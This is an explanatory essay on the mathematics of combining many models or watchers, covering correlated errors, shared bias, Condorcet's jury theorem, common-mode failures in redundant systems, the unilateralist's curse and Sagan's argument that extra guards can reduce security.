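Averaging three models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 reduces error more than averaging a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Negative correlation would be even better because the errors would tend to cancel, but it is hard to get in a large group. If two models err in exactly opposite directions, a third cannot be the opposite of both. The lowest correlation that all pairs of n models can share is −1/(n − 1), which for ten models is only about −0.11.

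Measured correlations between models are often high. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that 28 unbiased and uncorrelated epidemic models would have cut error by 97 per cent relative to a simple baseline, while the real ensemble cut it by 34 per cent.

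Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied the source of the correlation. They asked 15 language models 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate, about 350 times each. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. On any single question, a model's answers scattered independently around its typical answer. But the typical answer was wrong by a different amount on each question, and repeating the question could not reveal this error. A group of agents answering one question could therefore produce estimates that scatter as independent ones would but are still wrong for a common reason.

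### Bias that every model shares

So far the errors have been zero on average. If every model also has a bias b, meaning that it is too high by b on average, the expected squared error of the group's average becomes

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The number of models does not appear in the first term, so a shared bias never averages out. Suppose b is 10, σ is 20 and r is 0.5. One model has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. Ten models reduce this to 100 + 220 = 320, and adding more cannot reduce it below 300. Biases in opposite directions do cancel, because the first term depends on the group's average bias. This is the strongest argument for including a model that simplifies differently from the rest.

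When the bias is large, a bigger group can be less likely to come close to the truth. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students to guess how many sweets were in a jar. The jar held 636 and the average guess was 531. When they drew random groups of five from these guesses, the group's average fell within 5 per cent of the truth about 14 per cent of the time. Groups of 20 or more did worse than a single guess drawn at random, and their chance of coming that close shrank towards zero as they grew, because their averages settled near 531.

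*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a group's expected error, apart from noise that no model could predict, equals its average bias plus its average variance minus its diversity. The formula holds for several measures of error. It limits how much accuracy a group should give up for diversity, because more diversity is certain to help only if average bias and average variance stay fixed. In the paper's experiment on recognising handwritten digits, groups of small neural networks were considerably more diverse than groups of large ones, but the large networks did better as a group because each was more accurate.

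### Averaging or choosing the best model

If one model is known to be much better than the others, it is better to use it alone than to take a simple average of them all. For example, if two unbiased models have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 10 and 20, their expected squared errors are 100 and 400, and that of their average is (100 + 400)/4 = 125.

When two models' errors are uncorrelated, their simple average beats the better model as long as the worse model's standard deviation is less than about 1.73 times the better one's. This limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9. A second model that makes nearly the same errors is therefore worth including only if it is nearly as good. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five language models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams that each used only one of the models, but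 no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

Giving the better of the two uncorrelated models 80 per cent of the weight improves on both options, bringing the expected squared error down to 80. The right weights depend on the models' errors and the correlation between them, and Krogh and Vedelsby noted that the best weight for a poor or redundant model may be zero. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a group of models that classify cases should contain the most accurate ones if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, some error remains no matter how many models the group contains, and the way to reduce it is to choose models that overlap less.

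All of this assumes that someone knows how good the models are. Suppose that a health agency has the two models with standard deviations of 10 and 20 but doesn't know which is which, so it picks the one that did better in the past. If the errors follow a bell curve and there are ten past cases, it will nearly always pick the better model, and its expected squared error will be about 106. With three past cases, it will pick the worse model about one time in seven, and its expected squared error will be about 143, compared with 125 if it averaged the two models. With no past cases, it can only guess, and its expected squared error will be 250.

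An agency facing an unfamiliar disease has few precedents to show which of its models will do best, and the model that did best on influenza may not do best on the new disease. The strongest mathematical reason to average the models is therefore to protect against choosing a bad one, even though the average may well be worse than the best model. The same lack of precedents makes it hard to estimate how correlated the models' errors will be. Models whose errors are unrelated in ordinary winters may all leave out the same feature of a new disease, in which case the agency has fewer effectively independent models than it would estimate from its records.

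### How an average can hide a threat

Averaging hid the wastewater analyst's warning in a panel of three, and the effect is stronger in a larger group. Suppose nine of ten models leave out the route by which a disease spreads and put the chance of an outbreak at 1 per cent, while the tenth includes it and gives 90 per cent. The average is 9.9 per cent, far below the agency's threshold of 50 per cent.

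Averaging suits estimates of a quantity, because the true value may well lie between them. These ten models are rival accounts, like the two models of a donation, so the tenth has either detected something important or is wrong, and the average of 9.9 per cent is not a good description of the danger in either case.

The agency can still miss the outbreak even though the identity holds. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to probabilities by counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the outbreak happens, the average has a squared error of 0.812, the models' average squared error is 0.883, and the spread is 0.071. The average does better than a typical model, as the identity guarantees, but its error is still large.

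Some other ways of combining the estimates obscure the warning even more. The median is 1 per cent. Wood and colleagues show that if one scores probabilities by their logarithms, the decomposition requires a rescaled geometric mean, which here is about 2 per cent. Adding models can also obscure the warning, since 90 more that leave out the same route would lower the ordinary average to 1.9 per cent.

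The average, 9.9 per cent, is the correct probability if each of the ten models is equally likely to be the right one. It may also be high enough to act on. If missing an outbreak is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the probability is above about 1 per cent, and the average is well above that. The agency misses the warning when it sets its threshold too high or when many of its models have the same gap.

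Even with a sensible threshold, averaging hides whether the models disagree. Ten models that each gave 9.9 per cent would produce the same average as nine at 1 per cent and one at 90 per cent. In the second case, the agency can find out what the outlying model includes that the others leave out, then check whether the disease spreads that way. The answer would probably move the agency's estimate close to either 1 or 90 per cent. To notice the disagreement, the agency needs to see the spread or the highest estimate alongside the average, and it will have to spend time investigating some outlying estimates that turn out to be wrong.

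## The mathematics of detecting a threat with several watchers

Many agents that watch for danger, such as smoke detectors and duty officers, either raise an alarm or stay silent rather than report a probability. The decision rule for a group of them is therefore the number of alarms needed for the group to act.

Suppose a health agency has five watchers who report every week. Each detects 60 per cent of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the weeks without one, and their errors are independent. If the agency acts on a single alarm, it misses an outbreak only when all five watchers miss it, with a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But it also acts on a false alarm in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, of the weeks without an outbreak. If it waits for a majority, it has almost no false alarms but detects only 68 per cent of outbreaks, not much more than a single watcher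 would.

The last column of the table assumes that an outbreak occurs in 1 week out of 1,000.

| Rule | Outbreaks detected | Harmless weeks with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher alone | 60% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.12% | 37% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.003% | 92% |

In 100,000 weeks there would be 100 outbreaks. An agency that acted on a single alarm would detect 99 of them, but it would also have about 22,600 false alarms, or 228 for each outbreak it detected. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that looks for intruders on computer networks. He argued that because intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits the software's usefulness.

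The best rule depends on how much worse a missed outbreak is than a false alarm. Over 100,000 weeks, an agency that lowers its threshold from three alarms to two detects 23 more outbreaks and has about 2,140 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than 93 times as much harm as a false alarm. Going from two alarms to one detects only about 8 more outbreaks and adds about 20,300 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2,650 times as harmful.

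Majority voting is therefore not automatically the best rule. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, trace its reputation to the assumption that a group can make only one kind of error. They show that when misses and false alarms are separate errors, a threshold other than a majority often does better. A whole group of animals may flee when a few of its members react to a predator, since a needless escape does much less harm than a missed attack. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* gives this example and cites a proof by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush that the best threshold depends on the size of the group and the reliability of its information.

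Several watchers can also reduce both missed outbreaks and false alarms. A single watcher who becomes more cautious detects more outbreaks but also raises more false alarms. If the group responds only when at least two of the five watchers raise an alarm, it detects 91 per cent of outbreaks with fewer than half of a single watcher's false alarms. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* reports that pooling radiologists' readings also reduced both kinds of error, with little further gain beyond about nine readers.

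### Condorcet's jury theorem

The figure of 68 per cent for a majority of five illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members must be right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

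If each watcher detects less than half of outbreaks, adding watchers makes a majority vote less likely to detect one. If each watcher detected only 40 per cent of outbreaks, a majority of five would detect 32 per cent, and a majority of a very large group would detect almost none. An agency that acted on a single alarm from the same five watchers would detect 92 per cent.

For this purpose, watchers have to be right more than half the time when there is an outbreak. Someone who never raises an alarm is right in 99.9 per cent of weeks, but a thousand such people would detect nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) includes a version of the theorem with this stricter condition. In a criminal trial, each judge must be more likely right than wrong whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

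Independence is harder to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes are still correlated if the same lying witness, textbook or overheated courtroom affects them all. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that nobody can justify independence and competence at once.

If we fix the evidence in a single trial, the judges' votes are plausibly independent, because everything the judges have in common is already given and one vote provides no further information about another. But most of the judges may well be wrong about that trial, for example because an innocent defendant has confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer cannot rule that out without knowing who did it. Across all trials, judges are presumably right more often than not. But some trials have more misleading evidence than others,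 so one judge's mistake makes it more likely that the others are mistaken too.

In 2013, Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a theorem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that allows for cases with misleading evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, as long as judges are competent by any given margin more often than they are incompetent by that margin. But as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side, instead of approaching 1. If the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, even a huge jury will get about one verdict in ten wrong.

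Disagreement among watchers is poor evidence that the group is working badly, because watchers who meet all of Condorcet's conditions will still disagree much of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a person who puts a yes-or-no question to several AI systems would see at least two of them on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the person would see such a split about 61 per cent of the time, even though the majority would be right more than 99.999 per cent of the time. The health agency's five watchers would not be unanimous in about 91 per cent of outbreaks.

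### Why watchers chosen separately still fail together

Dietrich's observation that cases vary has an exact counterpart in engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to protect flight computers from programming errors by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that we should still expect programs written in complete isolation to fail together.

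Let t(x) be the probability that a watcher chosen at random misses case x. For software, this is the share of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on input x. If an agency chooses two watchers separately, the probability that both miss a given case x is t(x) × t(x), or t(x)². The agency does not know which case will come next, so it needs the average of t² over all cases, written E[t²]. By definition, the variance of t is E[t²] − (E[t])². Therefore

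P(both miss) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The term (E[t])² is the probability the agency would calculate if it assumed independence. A variance cannot be negative, so the true probability is never lower than this, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 90 per cent of threats are easy to detect and 10 per cent are hard, and each watcher misses 1 per cent of the easy threats and 60 per cent of the hard ones. Each watcher's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9 per cent. If misses were independent across all threats, two watchers would both miss 0.069², or about 0.5 per cent of them. If misses are independent only within each group, the figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6², or about 3.6 per cent.

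When one watcher misses a threat, there is an 87 per cent chance that the threat is a hard one, so the chance that the second watcher also misses it rises from 6.9 to 52 per cent. The watchers fail together because they find the same threats difficult, even though neither has influenced the other.

The assumption of independence becomes more misleading as the number of watchers grows. Five watchers would all miss about 1 threat in 130, whereas the independence calculation gives 1 in 640,000. This matters even when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99 per cent of cases correctly and the average program fails in 0.58 per cent of all cases. Two programs fail together in 0.37 per cent of cases, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent,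 because all the failures fall within the remaining 1 per cent.

The same mathematics applies to identical machines. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If the first pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all pumps of that type fail in 10 per cent of conditions and none fail otherwise, so a second pump adds nothing.

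The formula also shows that training would help most on hard threats. If training halved the watchers' miss rate on these threats, from 60 to 30 per cent, a single watcher would miss 3.9 per cent of all threats, almost as few as two untrained watchers would both miss. Two trained watchers would both miss only 0.9 per cent. Halving the miss rate on easy threats instead would barely change how often two watchers fail together.

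Majority voting does worse than the single-alarm rule on hard cases. In the example, more than half of watchers miss each hard threat, so a majority vote in a large enough group will miss nearly all of them. A majority vote of three watchers misses 6.5 per cent of all threats, slightly fewer than one watcher alone. The rate rises to 6.8 per cent with five watchers and 7.1 per cent with seven, and approaches 10 per cent as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in hypothetical cases, where adding programs first reduces failures and then increases them. They thought such hard inputs would be unusual in software. In a more typical case, they calculated that five programs would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently.

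Correlated errors can be an advantage when the errors are false alarms. If all five of the agency's watchers raised their false alarms in the same weeks, an agency that acted on a single alarm would have false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless weeks, instead of 23 per cent if the errors were independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that, for pairs of AI components with positively correlated errors, assuming independence overestimates the chance that at least one errs and underestimates the chance that both do. The best watchers for a single-alarm rule would therefore miss different threats but raise false alarms about the same harmless events.

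### Watchers with different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the watchers come from the same population, so the same cases are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to watchers who use different methods. If a random watcher using method A misses case x with probability a(x), and a random watcher using method B misses it with probability b(x), then

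P(both miss) = E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the watchers fail together less often than independent watchers would.

Suppose one team tracks clinic visits and another tests wastewater. Each finds 10 per cent of threats hard to detect, and misses 60 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. No threat is hard for both. For the 80 per cent of threats that are hard for neither team, the probability that both miss is 0.01 × 0.01. For the 20 per cent that are hard for one team, it is 0.6 × 0.01. Together the teams miss 0.13 per cent of threats, compared with 0.5 per cent if their misses were independent across all threats and 3.6 per cent if both used the same method.

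The joint miss rate depends on how many threats are hard for both teams. If 1 per cent of all threats are hard for both, as chance would produce, the joint miss rate is the same as under independence. If 5 per cent are hard for both, it is 1.9 per cent. Each team's average miss rate is the same in every version of the example, so the versions can't be told apart from either team's own record.

Even if the covariance is positive, mixing methods usually helps. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b². A mixed pair therefore misses no more threats than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. When a single alarm is enough, according to Littlewood and colleagues, an agency with five watchers and three equally good methods should, other things being equal, spread the watchers as evenly as possible, with two on each of two methods and one on the third.

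Replacing one of two watchers with a watcher that uses an inferior method can increase the number of missed threats, even when the covariance is negative. Suppose method B misses 60 per cent of the threats that are hard for A and 90 per cent of all the others. The covariance is negative because the threats that are hardest for A are the easiest for B. But one watcher using A and one using B together miss 4.4 per cent of threats, while two watchers using A miss 3.6 per cent. An agency therefore needs to know roughly how good each method is to tell whether the extra diversity is worth having.

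Under majority voting, diversity can be harmful even when all the methods are equally good. Imagine four equally common kinds of threat and three watchers who each miss two kinds. They could divide their misses in two ways:

- All three detect one kind, and each of the other kinds gets past a different pair of watchers. The group then misses nothing if a single alarm is enough, but a majority misses 75 per cent of threats.
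- All three miss one kind, and each of the other kinds gets past only one watcher. The group then misses 25 per cent of threats under either rule.

In both arrangements, each watcher misses half of all threats and the misses of any two watchers are uncorrelated. A majority vote in the first arrangement nevertheless misses more threats than three copies of one watcher, which would miss 50 per cent. Pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the error of an average, but here they do not determine how well a vote or an alarm works. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

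In all these examples, the important difference between watchers is which threats they miss, and watchers that look very different can still miss the same ones. Aircraft often carry instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles, which makes a single physical fault less likely to disable them all. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that the designers of two such systems may find the same situations hard to program for. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that 12 AI models wrote for 224 problems in five programming languages. The programs varied in structure but frequently failed on the same inputs, and majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

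### Threats that every watcher misses

If a single alarm is enough, n watchers from the same population all miss a random threat with probability E[tⁿ], where t(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen watcher misses threat x. As n grows, tⁿ shrinks towards zero for every threat that a watcher has some chance of detecting, but stays at 1 for threats that no watcher can detect. The group's miss rate therefore falls towards the share of threats in this shared blind spot, where t(x) = 1, and can never go below it. If that share is 1 per cent, even a thousand watchers will miss at least 1 per cent of threats.

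Majority voting has a higher floor on its miss rate, because a large group voting by majority also misses every threat that more than half of the watchers would miss. In the example with easy and hard threats, a single-alarm rule with enough watchers would catch nearly everything, whereas a majority vote would miss all the hard threats.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a blind spot shared by a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only about a sixth of the items. A judge prone to the same mistake could not have corrected the others, however accurate it was on the remaining items.

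A poor watcher with an unusual method may be more valuable here than an excellent one with the usual method. Someone who misses 80 per cent of all threats but detects half of those in the group's blind spot would halve the group's minimum miss rate. Such a person is hard to recognise, because the group cannot list the threats it is unaware of, and she will look like the worst candidate on the threats it does know about.

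Some threats may be impossible to detect in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all the evidence available to a group can fail to settle the correct answer, and then even an ideal interpretation may be wrong. If a pathogen leaves no trace in any clinic, sewer or blood sample until it is widespread, no choice of watchers would catch it early until someone invents a new test.

### Estimating how often watchers fail together

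To calculate t(x) for a real threat, an agency would need to see how a large number of watchers of the same kind respond to it, and it rarely has more than a few. The model also describes the average pair of watchers that a process would produce, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how dependent failures are rather than assume a figure, and they see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two experiments. They found a positive correlation in the one that used separately written programs, and a negative correlation only in the more contrived one, which used deliberately planted errors.

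Each watcher's own miss rate is a poor guide to how often all of them will miss the same threat. If two watchers each miss 6.9 per cent of threats, they could miss exactly the same ones or entirely different ones, so the share missed by both could be anything from 0 to 6.9 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that bounds of this kind cannot be narrowed without information about how the errors are related.

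An agency can learn more by sorting threats into classes. If it knows that each of two watchers misses 1 per cent of familiar diseases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, it can multiply the miss rates within each class and then average the results, which gives 3.6 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators reject any claim of a joint miss rate below such a figure, because cases within a class usually also differ in difficulty, which can raise the joint miss rate. For example, if both watchers miss the same 60 per cent of unfamiliar diseases, the true rate is 6 per cent.

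Engineers also use a rule of thumb, the *beta factor*, which is the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed from the same cause. Littlewood cites data showing values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. He describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. To meet that target, each component could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent, but only about 5 times in 1,000 with a realistic allowance for common causes. He doubts that the beta factor stays constant as components improve. If engineers remove the faults unique to each component but leave the shared ones, a larger proportion of the remaining failures will be joint.

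The most direct method is to test the watchers together on the same cases and count how often they all fail, but this takes many cases. To be 99 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, engineers need to see about 4,600 in a row without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed a test of that kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency.

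A health agency can't stage 4,600 outbreaks to test its watchers. Suppose it faces one serious threat a year, and 3.6 per cent of threats get past both of its watchers. A joint miss would happen about once every 28 years on average, but there is a 36 per cent chance that 28 years would pass without one. The agency would need about 82 years without a joint miss to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. Its record may also be incomplete, since a threat that everyone misses is recorded only if someone discovers it later.

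Even a long and complete record may be misleading about an unprecedented threat, because it comes from a different mix of cases. If unfamiliar diseases rose from 10 to 50 per cent of all threats, the joint miss rate in the example would rise from 3.6 to 18 per cent, with no change in the watchers. The agency could simulate outbreaks in drills to get more data on unfamiliar diseases. The drills would reveal joint failures that their designers had thought to test for, but they would leave out any threat that both the designers and the watchers had failed to imagine.

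## Theory of what happens when the agents act

When a watcher raises a false alarm, the health agency can investigate before it does anything drastic. It loses this safeguard if each watcher can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories have each developed a vaccine that spreads from person to person, and any of them could release it but nobody could recall it. The vaccine would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them releases it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent, eight times the chance for any single laboratory.

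### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise whenever each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, even if they all care only about the common good.

In their model, the step has a true value V, and each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error. An agent goes ahead if her estimate is above zero, so someone goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that someone does is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The average of ten estimates would usually be close to −1, but the highest would typically be about 0.5.

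Diversity makes a harmful release more likely. If the ten laboratories always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5 per cent. The differences in reasoning that help a group notice more threats also make it more likely that one member will find a reason to do something harmful.

One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

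The obvious remedy is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this takes time, and the agents may not know who else is able to act. Sometimes the information is itself dangerous to spread. The agents may also still disagree afterwards.

An agent can correct for the curse without talking to the others by borrowing a method from auctions. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so careful bidders lower their offers. Similarly, an agent can ask what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value and the errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An agent in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four only if it is above 1. To use this method, she needs to know roughly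 how many others there are and how they will decide.

The last proposal, "comply in action, defy in thought", is that agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide whether to act. The agents could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or hold back whenever they expect they would lose one. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may act would cut the laboratories' risk from 40 to 5 per cent. A majority vote would cut it to about 3 in a million if their errors were independent. But a vote among the people who are able to act may lean towards action, because those who thought the step harmful may never have developed the means to take it.

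The curse works in reverse when any one agent can block a step. Suppose the vaccine would do more good than harm, but all ten laboratories must consent and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that nobody gets the vaccine is then 40 per cent. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) shows that someone who needs unanimous consent in effect has to persuade the most reluctant party. Adding parties can never make the most reluctant one more willing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes, though, presumably reflect national interests rather than errors about the common good.

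Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether their advice would have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that a leak would do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority, though it would still be a real bias. Famous examples can't settle the question, because nobody records the harmful steps that people decided not to take.

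Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such checks are weak or missing. This seems right, because the danger depends on whether anyone can stop or reverse an action as well as on how many people can take it.

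### Sagan's redundancy problem

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. In engineering, *redundancy* means having backups that can do a job if something else fails. Sagan wrote about the number of guards rather than their variety, but varied agents also have to work alongside one another.

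A backup can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the aircraft crashes on 2.8 per cent of flights. With four, it hardly ever loses all its power, but it crashes on 3.9 per cent of flights because there are more engines that can explode. Sagan cites Boeing's argument that, for a similar reason, its 777 is safer with two engines.

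Each added guard raises the chance that at least one is an infiltrator, just as each added engine raises the chance that one explodes. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being an infiltrator, a force of five includes at least one about 5 per cent of the time, and a force of twenty about 18 per cent. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* reports that Sagan makes this point about bodyguards. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* discusses the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, whose own bodyguards killed her in 1984.

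Sagan also found a Cold War example, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells. The United States kept a B-52 bomber in the air above its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, American commanders would have lost both the radar and the bomber at once and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

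People may also make less effort when they expect someone else to catch a problem, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure, but a smaller team might have missed the mistake too.

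Shirking has to be severe before it outweighs the benefit of an extra watcher. If one watcher detects 60 per cent of threats, two independent watchers do better as long as each detects more than 37 per cent. *Redundancy and Reliability* proves that a larger team can still be less reliable, unless a slight relaxation already saves each member enough effort. The temptation to skip a check may be stronger when the danger falls on somebody else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies AI agents in this position. Under one set of instructions, an agent must pay for a check whenever it cannot see the hazard to the next agent's case, however confident it is about its own task.

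Sagan's third concern, *overcompensation*, is that people take more risks when they feel protected. NASA had long known that the O-ring seals on the space shuttle's boosters were a problem. But each seal had a backup behind it, and Downer thinks this may have made NASA overconfident before the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried versions in which each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent, or 5 per cent, of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

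| Effect of each extra guard on every guard | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Lose 15 per cent of current value | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Lose 5 per cent of current value | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Bunn also thought that extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might stay and fight. One traitor among twenty guards also does less damage than one among five. Bunn suggested measuring these effects in mock attacks, in which both sides carry weapons like those in laser tag.

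*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a facility that keeps hiring guards whenever security seems too low. Security fell when there were more guards than managers could supervise, because infiltrators could get in more easily. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but it led the facility to hire more guards, which made infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it led the facility to take on risky work until it had no margin left. Security did not fall when supervision expanded along with the guard force. Ghaffarzadegan assumed the strength of each effect, so the simulation shows how hiring could backfire but not how often it does.

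Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further than Bunn, arguing that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security. An aircraft can keep flying on its second engine alone, but one guard can't necessarily defend a plant alone.

More variety, rather than fewer agents, is the remedy for some common causes of failure. Downer describes an airliner whose three engines all failed because the same mechanics had serviced them and left out the same seals. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

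### Conflict, delay and coordination

Responses that would each work alone can cancel each other out. One farmer may release ladybirds to eat her aphids while her neighbour sprays insecticide, which drifts across the fence and kills the ladybirds. Bostrom and colleagues mention a related danger, that agents who disagree about a reversible step may keep undoing each other's work at great expense.

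Agents who think alike may have the opposite problem, making the same choice when they need to divide into groups. Suppose half of ten hospitals should take outbreak patients and the other half should stay open for everyone else. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) measures the loss from a division as (f − q)², where f is the fraction of agents who take part and q is the target fraction. If n agents each take part independently with probability q, the expected loss is q(1 − q)/n, or 0.025 for the ten hospitals. If they all make the same choice, with probability q of taking part, the expected loss is q(1 − q), or 0.25. If they follow a plan that names the five hospitals, the loss is zero.

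In the study, AI agents did a task like this without being able to communicate. Under four of the settings, answers to a repeated prompt agreed in 78 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for independent choices. Copies of one model with the same information may therefore all volunteer or all hold back. Independent agents would divide the work better than copies, but not as well as agents with a plan.

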